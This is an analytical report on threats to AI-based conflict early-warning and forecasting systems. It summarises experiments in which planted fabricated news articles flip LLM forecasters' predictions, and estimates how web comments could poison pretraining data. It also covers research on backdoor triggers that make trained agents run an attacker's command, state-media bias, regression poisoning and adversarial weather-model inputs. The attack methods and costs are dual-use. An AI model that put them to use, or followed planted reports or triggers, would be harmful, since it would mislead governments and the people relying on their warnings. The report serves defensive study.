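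*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate system from the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten AI agents each do their own research, choosing each search based on the results of the last. A supervising agent looks for points on which they disagree and runs extra searches to settle them. Simply asking a model to merge the ten forecasts had worked worse than averaging them, because the model gave too much weight to outliers. That fault would help an attacker whose article reached only one agent.

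The system's last step corrects for language models' tendency to give probabilities too close to 50%. In Zhang and Stadie's version, the software raises the odds to the power √3. This improves accuracy on ordinary days, but it also amplifies the effect of a false report. An article that doubles the uncorrected odds multiplies the corrected odds by 2^√3, or about 3.3.

A ministry could avoid planted articles by turning off its model's search, but the forecasts would be less accurate. On ForecastBench questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, Alur and colleagues measured a Brier score of 0.116 for a model without search and 0.085 for one with it (lower is better).

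### One article against a small model

Lu and Zhang took 500 ForecastBench questions whose outcomes were already public and gave their forecasters an archive of 17.4 million English-language news articles. To keep the forecasters from finding the answers, they let each one search only the roughly two million articles that a web crawler had collected in the 60 days before the forecast date. The forecasters ran on open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, small enough for a single graphics card. A model of the same size wrote the fabricated reports, which the researchers added to their private copy of the archive and did not publish.

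Some forecasts change even when nobody interferes, because a language model gives a slightly different answer each time. When Lu and Zhang ran one forecaster twice on the unaltered archive, 12% of its forecasts moved across 50% by chance. Extra articles on the topic may also change a forecast whatever they say. As a control, the researchers added five neutral articles to each question, which gave equal weight to both outcomes. These pushed 30% of the forecasts that had been below 50% above it. The planted articles, which all pointed towards yes, did much more:

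| Added for each question | Forecasts that crossed 50% |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a second run) | 12% |
| Five neutral articles | 30% |
| One planted article | 56% |
| Three planted articles | 70% |
| Five planted articles | 74% |
| Ten planted articles | 89% |

After subtracting the control, the slant in five articles accounts for 44 percentage points. There is no matching control for a single planted article, but if one neutral article would have moved between 12% and 30% of forecasts, the slant of one planted article accounts for between 26 and 44 points.

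The researchers also used articles to push each forecaster away from its original answer, moving low forecasts up and high ones down. Five articles flipped 69% of the plain forecaster's answers and 73% of a better-calibrated version's. The better-calibrated version's Brier score rose from 0.18 to 0.37, worse than if it had answered 50% every time.

The publisher's name made almost no difference. The articles raised the average forecast by 0.215 under the name of a major news agency, 0.212 under the name of an obscure website, and 0.214 under the names of the archive's most common outlets. An intelligence officer using the Admiralty scale would have graded the source's reliability, but the model's reasoning never took the source into account. An attacker therefore does not need to impersonate a well-known newspaper.

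After allowing for the neutral control, planted articles pointing towards yes raised the better-calibrated forecaster's forecasts by 0.22, compared with 0.18 for the plain version. This is surprising, because its instructions were to rely on how often such events usually happen and to treat single-source reports sceptically. Those instructions did make it more accurate on the clean archive, where its Brier score was 0.184, against 0.250 for the plain version. But it also kept at most five articles, and only those with the highest relevance ratings. Planted articles had an average rating of 5.8 out of 6 and genuine ones 3.4, so the stricter filter mostly removed genuine news. Of the five articles it could keep, an average of 3.7 were planted, compared with 4.1 out of ten for the plain version. A developer who tightens a relevance filter to improve accuracy may therefore make the system easier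 to manipulate.

These forecasters were poor even before the attack. Only 15% of the questions resolved yes, and answering 15% every time would have scored 0.127 (0.15 × 0.85), better than any of them. The plain forecaster did better with no news (0.159) than with it (0.250), because its forecasts rose with the number of articles it read, from an average of 0.20 with none to 0.46 with three to five. Such a model treats coverage of a possibility as evidence that it will happen. The neutral control removes part of this bias from the results, but the flip rates are still a poor guide to how a planted article would affect a system that a ministry might buy.

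### Stronger models and wider searches

Zhang and Stadie tested models closer to those in commercial use, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.20. They asked 183 questions about share prices and 308 resolved yes-or-no questions from prediction markets and ForecastBench on sport, politics and economic releases. For each question they fabricated one news report, which contained only false news and no hidden instructions to the model. Each archive held two weeks of genuine news, divided into about 2,900 to 4,500 short passages.

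In a live attack, a fabricated article would have to be found by the system and then change its forecast. The experiment separated these two steps. In one version, the researchers gave the model the fabricated article along with four genuine passages and measured how often the article changed the forecast. In the other, they put the article in the archive, where the system might or might not find it.

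When models were given the article, 82% of the share-price forecasts that had opposed it switched to its side, as did 74% of the prediction-market forecasts. Repeating the share-price questions without any article reversed 17% of forecasts. Reversals on share prices ranged from 75% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 97% for Grok 4.20, so changing the model did not remove the problem.

On a set of 60 share-price questions, a simple forecaster that searches once found the planted article in 17% of runs. Rebuilt versions of two of the best systems on ForecastBench, the AIA Forecaster and a design by xAI (the company behind Grok) that averages eight independent runs, found it in 88% and 90% of runs. Ten agents that each phrase their searches differently will find more of the relevant news, but they will also find the planted article more often.

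When the wider systems found the planted article, they were less likely than a single forecast to follow it, mainly because each agent read about 22 passages instead of five. With three of the cheaper models, the rebuilt AIA Forecaster reversed 54% of the share-price forecasts that had opposed the article, compared with 80% for a single search. But with Grok 4.20, it reversed 96%.

Politics is the closest of the four subjects to a foreign ministry's work, and the article did more damage there than in sport:

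| Political questions | Reversed when shown the article | Runs that found it unaided | Reversed when searching unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search, one forecast | 88% | 33% | 31% |
| Rebuilt AIA Forecaster | 63% | 98% | 63% |
| Rebuilt xAI system | 77% | 97% | 74% |

For sport, the figures in the last column were 16%, 22% and 26%. Zhang and Stadie do not explain the difference. A team's past results may limit how much a single story can change a forecast, whereas one announcement can decide whether a minister resigns or a sanctions bill passes.

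To check that the effect came from the false claim, the researchers replaced the fabricated article with a genuine one from the same period. The genuine article changed 22% of decisions on share prices and 17% on prediction-market questions, about a third as many as the fabricated one, which changed 64% and 52%. Most of the effect therefore does not come from adding a new document alone. But the fabricated article described an event that bore directly on the question, while the genuine one was a report that the system's own search had passed over, so the control does not show that a model follows false news more readily than equally dramatic true news.

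### Why a model follows a false report

The models had no way to check the reports, because every event, real or invented, was dated after their training data ended. Zhang and Stadie showed four of the models each passage separately and asked whether it was fabricated. The four flagged 98% of the fabricated passages and 46% of the genuine ones. At those rates, in a feed where one article in a hundred is planted, about 46 genuine articles would be flagged for every planted one.

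When told that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, the models identified it 94% of the time, so they do pick up some difference between real and fabricated text. But a forecaster never gets that hint, and although its instructions warned that the evidence might be unreliable, only 4% to 6% of the written explanations questioned whether the reported event had happened. With a single search, 95% of the explanations gave the event as the reason for the forecast.

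In 29% of attacked runs of the rebuilt AIA Forecaster, the supervising agent's explanation noted that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. Noting this doubt was not enough to change the forecast, because the system keeps the agents' average unless the supervisor is highly confident. When the system did its own searching, the supervisor replaced the average in 15 of 180 runs, and in 11 of those it moved the forecast towards the planted article.

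A forecaster can allow for planted articles without detecting them. Suppose genuine truce reports appear in 40% of provinces that stay quiet and in 5% of those about to see fighting. A truce report then divides the odds of fighting by eight, and a 15% forecast falls to 2%. Now suppose that whenever fighting is coming, there is a 30% chance that the side preparing it will plant a false truce report. Truce reports will then appear in about 34% of provinces about to see fighting, so a report should lower the forecast only to 13%, and the alert should still go out. To make this adjustment, the forecaster must know who would gain from the story, which neither experiment asked a model to consider.

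### How average accuracy hides the damage

A ministry might expect its records to reveal an attack, because a system that follows false reports should make more mistakes. On share prices Zhang and Stadie found no such fall in average accuracy:

| Share-price questions | Right without the article | Right with it |
|---|---|---|
| All 183 | 48% | 52% |
| 87 where the article pointed the wrong way | 50% | 15% |
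| 96 where it pointed the right way | 46% | 86% |

The attacker had to write the planted article before knowing how the share price would move, and guessed correctly about half the time. The article improved some forecasts and spoiled others, and these effects cancelled out, so average accuracy stayed the same. However, the forecaster was now right mostly when the attacker had guessed correctly.

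A state planning an offensive knows the truce is false, so its article would always push the forecast in the wrong direction, but the damage might not be noticeable in the system's Brier score. In the country with 200 districts, suppose that a planted article lowers one district's forecast from 0.15 to 0.05 and fighting follows. The squared error for that district rises from 0.72 to 0.90. Averaged over all the districts, this adds 0.0009 to the month's Brier score, far less than the ordinary monthly variation.

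In a worse case from Lu and Zhang's results, planting only articles that pointed towards no improved the plain forecaster's Brier score from 0.250 to 0.217 and the calibrated one's from 0.184 to 0.177. Most of the questions resolved no, so lowering every forecast improved the average score. Wars are rarer than the events in those questions, so an adversary who planted reassuring news about every province could improve a ministry's system's record while removing the few warnings that mattered.

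### Two articles that contradict each other

An attacker might only want to confuse a forecasting model. Zhang and Stadie tried this by giving the models two fabricated articles about the same company, one favourable and one damaging. They expected the models to hedge by forecasting a share-price change too small for a trader to act on.

The models hedged less when given two contradictory articles than when given no false news. On the 41 questions in this test, 68% of the forecasts made without false news were too small to act on. With the two articles only 31% were, about the same as with one. The forecast followed the attacker's original article in 44% of cases, compared with 86% when that article appeared alone. In 83% of the written explanations the model mentioned the conflict, but none of the 614 hedged on the direction.

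The order of the articles could greatly change a single forecast. One model had forecast a rise of 0.6% over five days for the chip-maker Texas Instruments. The researchers then added false reports of a large contract with Apple and a government lawsuit. The model forecast a rise of 4.0% when the contract was listed first and a fall of 6.5% when the lawsuit was first. Across all the questions, coming first made a difference of only about nine percentage points, and the content of the articles mattered more.

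The rebuilt AIA Forecaster did somewhat better because agents on opposite sides partly cancelled each other out, but its forecasts were also no more cautious than before the attack. Analysts should therefore not assume that a confident forecast means the sources agreed.

### From markets and elections to wars

Neither team asked about the outbreak of a war. The closest questions are the 20 in Lu and Zhang's set that came from INFER, a forecasting programme at the University of Maryland that preceded the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Five planted articles aimed against the forecast flipped it on 70% of these questions. With only 20 questions, the true rate could be from about 50% to 85%, and the figure comes from the small, weak models.

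Both teams also counted forecasts that crossed 50%, while a ministry's alert threshold may be 10%. This could make a warning system easier to manipulate than the experiments suggest, since a forecast near the threshold needs to move only a few points to cross it. Five articles planted to raise the plain forecaster's average moved it up by 0.215, while five planted to lower it moved it down by only 0.097, because any news on the topic tended to push the forecasts up. False alarms would be easier to cause than missed warnings in a system of that kind.

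Some evidence suggests that models react slowly to real events. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), which tested models on a war that began after their training ended, cites an earlier finding that language models revise their forecasts too cautiously and inconsistently in response to new evidence. This may be consistent with the planted-article results, because a fabricated article can report exactly the development that would settle a forecasting question. Ordinary news seldom does, and the genuine articles in Zhang and Stadie's control moved forecasts very little.

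The effect is also weaker for forecasts further ahead. On a set of share-price questions from ForecastBench, the planted article reversed 72% of opposing forecasts for the next seven days and 54% for the next thirty. For the rebuilt AIA Forecaster, it reversed 53% and 38%. Conflict models such as CAST forecast up to six months ahead, so a planted article would probably have little effect on their users' longer-term plans. But a state that needs to avoid warnings for two weeks before an offensive falls within the range where the effect was strongest.

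The commercial designs found the article in about 90% of runs, but this rate may not hold on the open web. Zhang and Stadie worked from published descriptions and small archives, without the companies' own search engines. Lu and Zhang's archive was far larger, and their forecasters still retrieved the planted articles 84% of the time. The amount of genuine news on the exact question seems to matter more than the size of the archive. On questions about whether a price would pass a certain level, Zhang and Stadie's simple forecaster found the planted article in only 5% of cases, because many genuine price reports ranked above it.

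A planted article about Ukraine would compete with thousands of others, while one about northern Benin might have no competition. Research on chatbots also suggests that planted claims are more effective where coverage is sparse. The Cipher Brief reports a dispute over how often chatbots repeat false claims from a pro-Kremlin network. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that ten leading chatbots did so about a third of the time, while a study in the *Misinformation Review* put the figure nearer 5%. In that study, the failures clustered in topics with little credible coverage.

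Many government systems do not read articles directly. A planted report of a battle would affect CAST only if an ACLED researcher and the colleagues who review the records believed it. A false report of a truce would usually add no record. Databases that software compiles from the news, such as GDELT, lack this human check. The risk will grow if ministries adopt designs such as *ForecastAgentSearch* (2026), which proposes geopolitical early warning by teams of AI agents that read news reports alongside past events.

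Governments also have classified intelligence and people to review the results. In The Economist's test of RAND's system, the forecast for Iran used no secret sources and went out without the human vetting that agencies usually require. An embassy officer could phone a contact in the border province and learn within minutes that there was no truce, but the officer would need a reason to call. Human review usually starts with an alert, so it gives more protection against a false alarm than against a missed warning. If the planted article keeps the forecast below 0.10, no alert reaches an analyst and nobody checks whether the truce is real.

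### Public cases

Nobody has publicly reported a case in which planted news misled a government's early-warning system. The nearest known incident involved an AI error but no reported deception. In September 2026 CNN reported that American forces had prepared that spring to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East, believing it carried parts for nuclear weapons. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* recounts that an analyst had used a chatbot to examine intelligence about the cargo. The chatbot combined open sources with secret intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI to write up the findings as a standard report, which other officials treated as ordinary intelligence.

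Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and stopped the US operation to board the Chinese ship. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used. The case concerned a single target rather than a forecast, but it shows that a false conclusion can pass through an agency with classified sources and human reviewers, and that readers may be unable to tell where it came from once somebody rewrites it in the usual format.

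Public chatbots have repeated planted stories from the live web, which neither research team could test without publishing false news. A Reddit group planted invented stories, and DuckDuckGo's chatbot then told users that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A news channel then spread the claim (OECD, *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning*, 2026). ChatGPT and Gemini also repeated claims from a blog that a journalist had fabricated (OECD, *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog*, 2026). These chatbots were answering questions about the present, and nobody has measured how often planted stories affect live forecasting systems.

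The lack of a publicly known case of planted news misleading a government forecasting system is only weak evidence that none has happened. Agencies seldom publish their forecasts, let alone their failures, and a victim may not know it was attacked. An attacker can take the false article down once the offensive begins, and unless the agency has kept a copy of everything its system read, it will have no way to tell why its forecast was wrong.

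## Corrupted training data and shared models

A planted article misleads an AI forecaster only while the system's search can find it. False material in the model's training data stays in the model even if its author deletes the original page or the agency switches off the search. This data poisoning can happen years before the agency buys the system.

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. Many developers start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, extract the text and filter out what looks like junk. After pretraining, they train the model further on a much smaller set of chosen examples that teach it to answer questions and refuse dangerous requests. A forecasting company typically takes the finished model, adds search and sells the forecasts to a ministry. Neither the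 company nor the ministry sees the original web pages.

Several agencies may therefore depend on the same corrupted material without knowing it. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), calls this a "one-to-many risk". Suppose three allied ministries each have a system that misses a quarter of conflicts. If the systems fail independently, all three will miss 1.6% of conflicts (0.25³). If they share a base model and always fail together, the figure is 25%. Comparing forecasts with an ally would then be another form of circular reporting.

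Shared event data carries a similar risk. A false record that got past ACLED's reviewers would affect CAST and every other model trained on ACLED's data.

### What corrupted training data can do

The damage can be general degradation, a bias on one subject, or a hidden trigger, which researchers call a backdoor. These differ most in how easily an agency would notice them.

| Damage | What happens to the forecasts | What routine accuracy tests show |
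|---|---|---|
| General degradation | They get worse on every subject | A clear fall in accuracy |
| Bias on one subject | They are too low or too high for one country or topic | Little or no change in the average |
| Hidden trigger | They are normal until certain text appears in a question or document | Nothing, unless the test happens to include that text |

A general loss of accuracy harms a ministry least, because the ministry can see it and change supplier. A state planning an offensive would gain more from a bias that kept conflict forecasts for its neighbour low. A hidden trigger could stay inactive for years. If it were the name of a border town that nobody asks about until troops gather there, tests on past crises would not reveal it.

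### From a web comment to a training set

Anyone can add text to a stranger's web page by posting a comment. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often such a comment would reach a model. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. In their own copies of pages with comments, they replaced real comments with planted ones averaging 37.5 words, then processed the pages with the tools used to build Dolma 3, an open training set.

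Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The filters for junk, language and quality passed 28.8%, 40.4% and 47.1% of the pages that reached them, which multiplies out to 5.5%. The chance that a planted comment reaches the training data is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%.

Out of every 100,000 pages that an attacker tried, 3,400 would have comments, about 2,440 would still contain the planted text after extraction, and about 134 would reach the training set. The filters evaluate whole pages, so a short false comment usually passes or fails with the article above it. Advertisements also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but they would not help an attacker, because the researchers found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in the crawled pages.

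How serious 0.13% is depends on how many documents an attacker needs. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included documents designed to make the model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The trigger failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made larger models harder to poison.

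If 0.13% of attempts succeed, an attacker would have to try about 187,000 pages to get 250 comments into the training data. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. But only 23% of the pages with comments in their larger count accepted them without an account, so an attacker who could only post without one would have to try about 820,000 pages.

The comments are also much shorter than the documents Souly and colleagues used, which averaged 1,680 tokens (words or parts of words). A 37.5-word comment is roughly 50 tokens, so matching that volume of text would take about 8,400 surviving comments and attempts on more than six million pages. Nobody has tested whether the volume of text or the number of documents matters more in this case. An attacker who skipped pages without comment sections would need far fewer attempts, but moderators and spam filters, which the experiment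 left out, would remove some of the comments.

### What later training removes

Graf and colleagues also tested whether such text changes a model's answers. They trained five small models on data containing invented recommendations of one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and counted how often each model preferred the recommended company in new examples. Models trained without the recommendations preferred it slightly more than half the time. The table shows how many percentage points higher the rate was when the recommendations made up 0.1% of the training text, before and after later training on clean examples.

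| Model size (parameters) | Increase after pretraining | Increase after later training | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Later training removed more of the bias from the larger models. The last two rows are hard to tell apart because each score covers about 60 examples, so a single example changes it by 1.7 points. Pretraining with a hundredth as much false text shifted the largest model by 11.2 points, and about a fifth of that shift remained after later training.

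Hidden triggers showed the opposite pattern in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), working more often in larger models. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on text that was 0.1% corrupted, then used clean data to turn each one into an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. The trigger was a kind of ordinary text that might appear in a user's request, and it was meant to make the agent run a command the attacker chose. After all the later training, the smallest model ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 13% of test requests, the middle one on 52% and the largest on 93%.

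Without the trigger, the agents almost never ran the command. The 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on general ability tests, against 58.3% for a clean model, so those tests did not reveal the corruption. The corrupted documents also read like ordinary prose, which makes them hard to filter out.

The models in the two experiments overlap in size, so size alone cannot explain the difference. One likely reason is that later training mostly corrects behaviour that its examples bring out. Ordinary conversations may weaken a general preference for Boeing, but they do not affect a response that appears only with a trigger absent from those conversations.

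The high success rates required about half a million corrupted documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with a rarer trigger in the largest model, and the agent ran the command on 1.4% of test requests, compared with 20% at the full amount. They tried this only once. The finding that 250 documents are enough has therefore not yet been shown to apply to a harmful action that must survive a full course of later training. No one has shown that a trigger can lower a forecast, either. The agents repeated one fixed command, and the researchers do not know whether more complex behaviour would survive as well.

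### Bias from state media

A model can acquire a political bias without being attacked. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a public training set with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. It found long shared passages in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the set's Chinese-language text. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so excluding those sites would leave most of the material.

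To test the effect, the researchers further trained an open model on this kind of news. After 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to questions about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. The original model had been trained on little Chinese text, so a few thousand articles probably changed its answers more than they would have changed those of a model trained on plenty.

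Commercial models show a similar pattern. When Waight and colleagues asked them the same political questions in Chinese and English, human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, answers in the national language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free. Good Authority, a political science site, reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 across 38 countries. The cross-country results are correlational, and the researchers believe the influence has so far been unintentional.

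An early-warning system's forecast of unrest could rely too heavily on the account of the government facing that unrest. State media seldom report that their government is losing control of a province, so an analyst who asks about that province in the local language might get a probability of unrest that is too low, though nobody has measured this effect.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

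The Pravda network is a suspected attempt to create such a bias deliberately. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), it consists of about 150 websites that only republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, far more than the half million documents in the hidden-trigger experiment. A state can produce enough text, but would still have to get it past developers' filters.

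The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, coined the term "LLM grooming" for publishing text to influence language models. Its researchers' article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, refers only to the network's "potential intent" to do this.

Two different tests gave conflicting figures, about a third and about 5%, for how often chatbots repeat the network's false claims. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported the higher figure for NewsGuard in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. According to The Decoder, that test used 15 false stories the network spread between April 2022 and February 2025.

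*LLMs grooming or data voids* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported the lower figure. The researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots, running each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Five of the questions came from NewsGuard, three concerned well-known claims that major news outlets had debunked, and five closely followed obscure stories on Pravda sites. Only 21 answers supported a false claim. The chatbots cited a Pravda site in 34 answers, but only four of those used the site to support the claim.

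The two results differ partly because the studies asked different questions and counted answers differently. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard did not publish its full list of questions or its scoring rules, chose obscure questions designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and did not separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. Their own study was small, testing four chatbots in English on a single day in April 2025. One of them, Gemini, supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers.

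Neither study shows that the network corrupted any model's training. The four chatbots in the smaller study could search the web, and Sadeghi and Blachez say the network targets the chatbots' "retrieved data". Articles that the chatbots found while answering could explain both results.

The most useful finding for a foreign ministry is that the citations of Pravda sites came from the narrow questions, at a rate of about one answer in ten. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to data voids, subjects on which credible sources have published little, so that a chatbot uses whatever it finds. Many of the places where governments most need early warning are data voids. The Cipher Brief argues that the 5% is not reassuring, because the failures occur in exactly the data voids that Russia is trying to fill.

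Data voids matter in training too, because a few false documents can make up a large share of the material on a topic. If the training data included 10,000 genuine documents about the war in Ukraine, twenty false ones would make up 0.2% of the total. If it included only 30 genuine documents about a district in northern Benin, twenty false ones would make up 40%. Graf and colleagues make a similar point about languages with little text online, where an attacker can more easily supply a large share of the text.

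Some developers already try to keep propaganda out of their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European language model whose developers removed the Pravda sites and other sites under EU sanctions from the training data. They also filtered Russian-language text by topic, because Russian law suppresses other views on some subjects. Blocking sites is not enough by itself. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) found that a blocklist missed most of the documents supporting Russian propaganda in a set of 2,183 search results in nine languages, because mainstream sites also carried it.

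### Small models and a few altered records

Some early-warning systems don't use a language model. A ministry might instead have a simple statistical model trained on a few hundred past crises, where each record affects the model much more than a single web page affects a language model.

Suppose the ministry has records of 300 crises, 20 of which resembled the present dispute between two militias over a road. Three of those 20 led to serious fighting, so the model gives a forecast of 3/20, or 0.15. This is above the threshold of 0.10, and an alert goes out. If an attacker changes two of the three records, 0.7% of the data, to show that the fighting died down, the forecast falls to 1/20, or 0.05, and there is no alert. If the ministry had 2,000 similar crises on file, 300 of which had escalated, the same two changes would lower the forecast only from 0.150 to 0.149.

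Most models also learn from less similar cases, which weakens the effect. Suppose that 15% of all 300 crises escalated, and that the model weights this overall rate and the rate among the 20 similar crises equally. After the two changes, the overall rate is 14.3% and the rate among similar crises is 5%. The forecast is their average, 9.7%, which is still just below the threshold.

A regression model predicts a number from several others. The usual way of fitting one can give extreme records even more influence, because it chooses the line with the smallest total of squared errors. A record 10 units from the line adds as much to that total as 100 records that are each one unit away, so a few extreme values can pull the line towards them.

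The standard demonstration is *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018), which corrupted the training data of a regression model that predicts how much warfarin a patient needs. Warfarin is a blood thinner, and a wrong dose can cause fatal bleeding or a clot. The attack changed the recommended doses of 75% of patients by an average of 93.49%, and those of a tenth of these patients by 358.89%. This was a research exercise, and no patient received a wrong dose.

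A follow-up, *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020), found that corrupting 2% of the records reduced the number of patients given an acceptable dose by up to 22%. In a file of 300 crises, 2% is six records. The figures would differ for a model such as CAST, which uses decision trees and far more data, but the weakness applies to any model with few examples of the event it predicts.

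A small dataset is easier for defenders to check. A historian could compare 300 past crises with newspapers and archives in a few weeks, whereas nobody can read the whole of Common Crawl. Jagielski and colleagues also kept the model's error within 1% of normal by leaving out the records that fitted worst during training. A conflict forecaster would have to use that method carefully, because it could also discard a real record of a sudden war in a peaceful country, which would fit badly too.

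### How real the threat is to governments

Hershkovitz argues that data poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" for states. Governments and armies increasingly depend on data and models they do not control, so an adversary can affect their decisions without breaking into a protected system or persuading an official. Analysts who check a model's answer against Wikipedia may be relying on a source the model learned from. Hershkovitz emphasizes poisoning that stays dormant until a crisis, and advises agencies to assume that some poisoning will occur and plan to work with unreliable systems.

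The memorandum supports this with four cases, none of which involves an early-warning system or a hidden trigger in a government's model:

- In 2016, users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations, taught it to post racist messages within 16 hours. Everyone could see the damage, and Microsoft shut it down.
- In 2023, researchers showed that an attacker could have corrupted at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia's documents in the copies that developers use for training. They also showed that about $60 would have been enough to corrupt 0.01% of some web-scale datasets.
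- The Pravda network placed more than 1,900 links in 44 language editions of Wikipedia. The memorandum says that the operation successfully poisons training data, but the chatbot studies cannot separate training from search.
- The warfarin attack took place in a laboratory.

The cases show that such attacks are possible and that at least one state-linked network publishes on the necessary scale, but not that anyone has corrupted a government's forecasts. However, a hidden trigger would leave no sign until somebody used it, and few agencies are likely to test for one.

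Exaggerating the threat is also harmful. Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often overstate their own influence, partly to justify their budgets, and that alarm about disinformation can reduce trust in credible news. If a ministry wrongly believed that an adversary had corrupted its model, it might ignore a sound warning, and the adversary would get the missed warning it wanted without having altered any data.

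## Altered measurements and falsified official figures

Systems that forecast from thermometers, satellite images or hospital counts depend on whoever supplies the numbers, often another government, though they are not exposed to planted articles or poisoned web pages. Weather forecasts use readings from many countries' satellites, and a ministry watching for epidemics abroad relies largely on what foreign health ministries choose to report.

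Betting can give people a reason to tamper with official measurements. The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* reports that the temperature at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes on the evening of 15 April 2026. A similar jump had occurred on 6 April. People had bet on each day's highest temperature on the betting website Polymarket, and *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) puts two of the winnings at $14,000 and $20,000. Weather enthusiasts noticed the spikes, and the French weather service complained to the police of tampering. Some of the enthusiasts suspected a hairdryer, but nobody has confirmed the cause.

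A false reading from one station rarely changes a national forecast, but it can trigger an insurance payout, because some policies pay automatically when a reading at a named station passes a set value. One of the people who reported the Paris jump runs a firm that certifies such policies at the airport. A relief fund that pays out based on the reading from a single rain gauge would have the same weakness.

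### How readings become a forecast

Weather readings are dense over Europe and sparse over the oceans, and they come from instruments that measure different things. Forecasters merge them into a complete global grid, a step called data assimilation. They start with the previous forecast of current conditions and correct it towards the new readings, giving more weight to instruments that usually have smaller errors.

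Suppose the previous forecast for a town is 17°C, with a usual error of 1°C, and a tampered station with a usual error of 1.5°C reports 22°C. The weight on the reading is 1²/(1² + 1.5²), or 0.31, so the merged value would be 17 + 0.31 × 5, or about 18.5°C. But quality checks would probably reject the reading before it was merged, because they flag gaps much larger than usual, and the forecast and station normally differ by about 1.8°C. A false reading of 18°C would pass, but it would move the merged value by only 0.3°C, and readings from neighbouring stations would reduce the effect further.

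GenCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, starts from two of these merged grids, one for now and one for 12 hours ago. It fills a new grid with random noise, then removes the noise in steps until the grid holds a plausible change in the weather over the next 12 hours. It adds that change to the current grid and repeats the process to forecast further ahead. Different random noise gives a different forecast, so running the model many times shows how likely a storm is.

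### The attack on GenCast

Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, looked for tiny alterations to the merged grids that would make GenCast forecast whatever an attacker wanted. Call the grids *X*, the alteration *δ* and the model *f*. Let *A* be a score that gets smaller as the forecast gets closer to the attacker's aim. The attacker's problem is then to

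minimise *A*(*f*(*X* + *δ*)) subject to sd(*δ*) ≤ *ε*,

where sd(*δ*) is the typical size of the alteration to each weather variable and *ε* is the largest size that would pass as ordinary error. For a false storm over London, *A* could be minus the lowest wind speed forecast anywhere in the area, so that making *A* small makes even the calmest spot windy.

The researchers set the limit by imagining an attacker who controls one polar-orbiting satellite. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) merges data from about 100 satellites, so an average one accounts for roughly 1% of the error from observations. The researchers let the attacker raise the total noise in the grid by at most 0.25%.

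The researchers tested false events at 100 sites drawn from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres. For each site, they chose a random date in 2022 and altered the grids two days before the target time. They counted a value as extreme if it was in roughly the top 1% for that place.

| Forecast | Extra noise needed for a false extreme | Average change at the 0.25% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | about 0.08% | +111 km/h |
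| Temperature | about 0.08% | +24.6°C |
| Rain over 12 hours | under 0.05% | +221 mm |

The attack makes small changes all over the globe. Imgrund and colleagues describe it as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, but that figure is the rise in total noise, not the share of measurements altered. Independent errors add as squares, so alterations 4% as large as the usual error raise the total noise by only √(1 + 0.04²) − 1, or 0.08%. Where the merged temperature is usually wrong by 1°C, the attack would typically change it by about 0.04°C.

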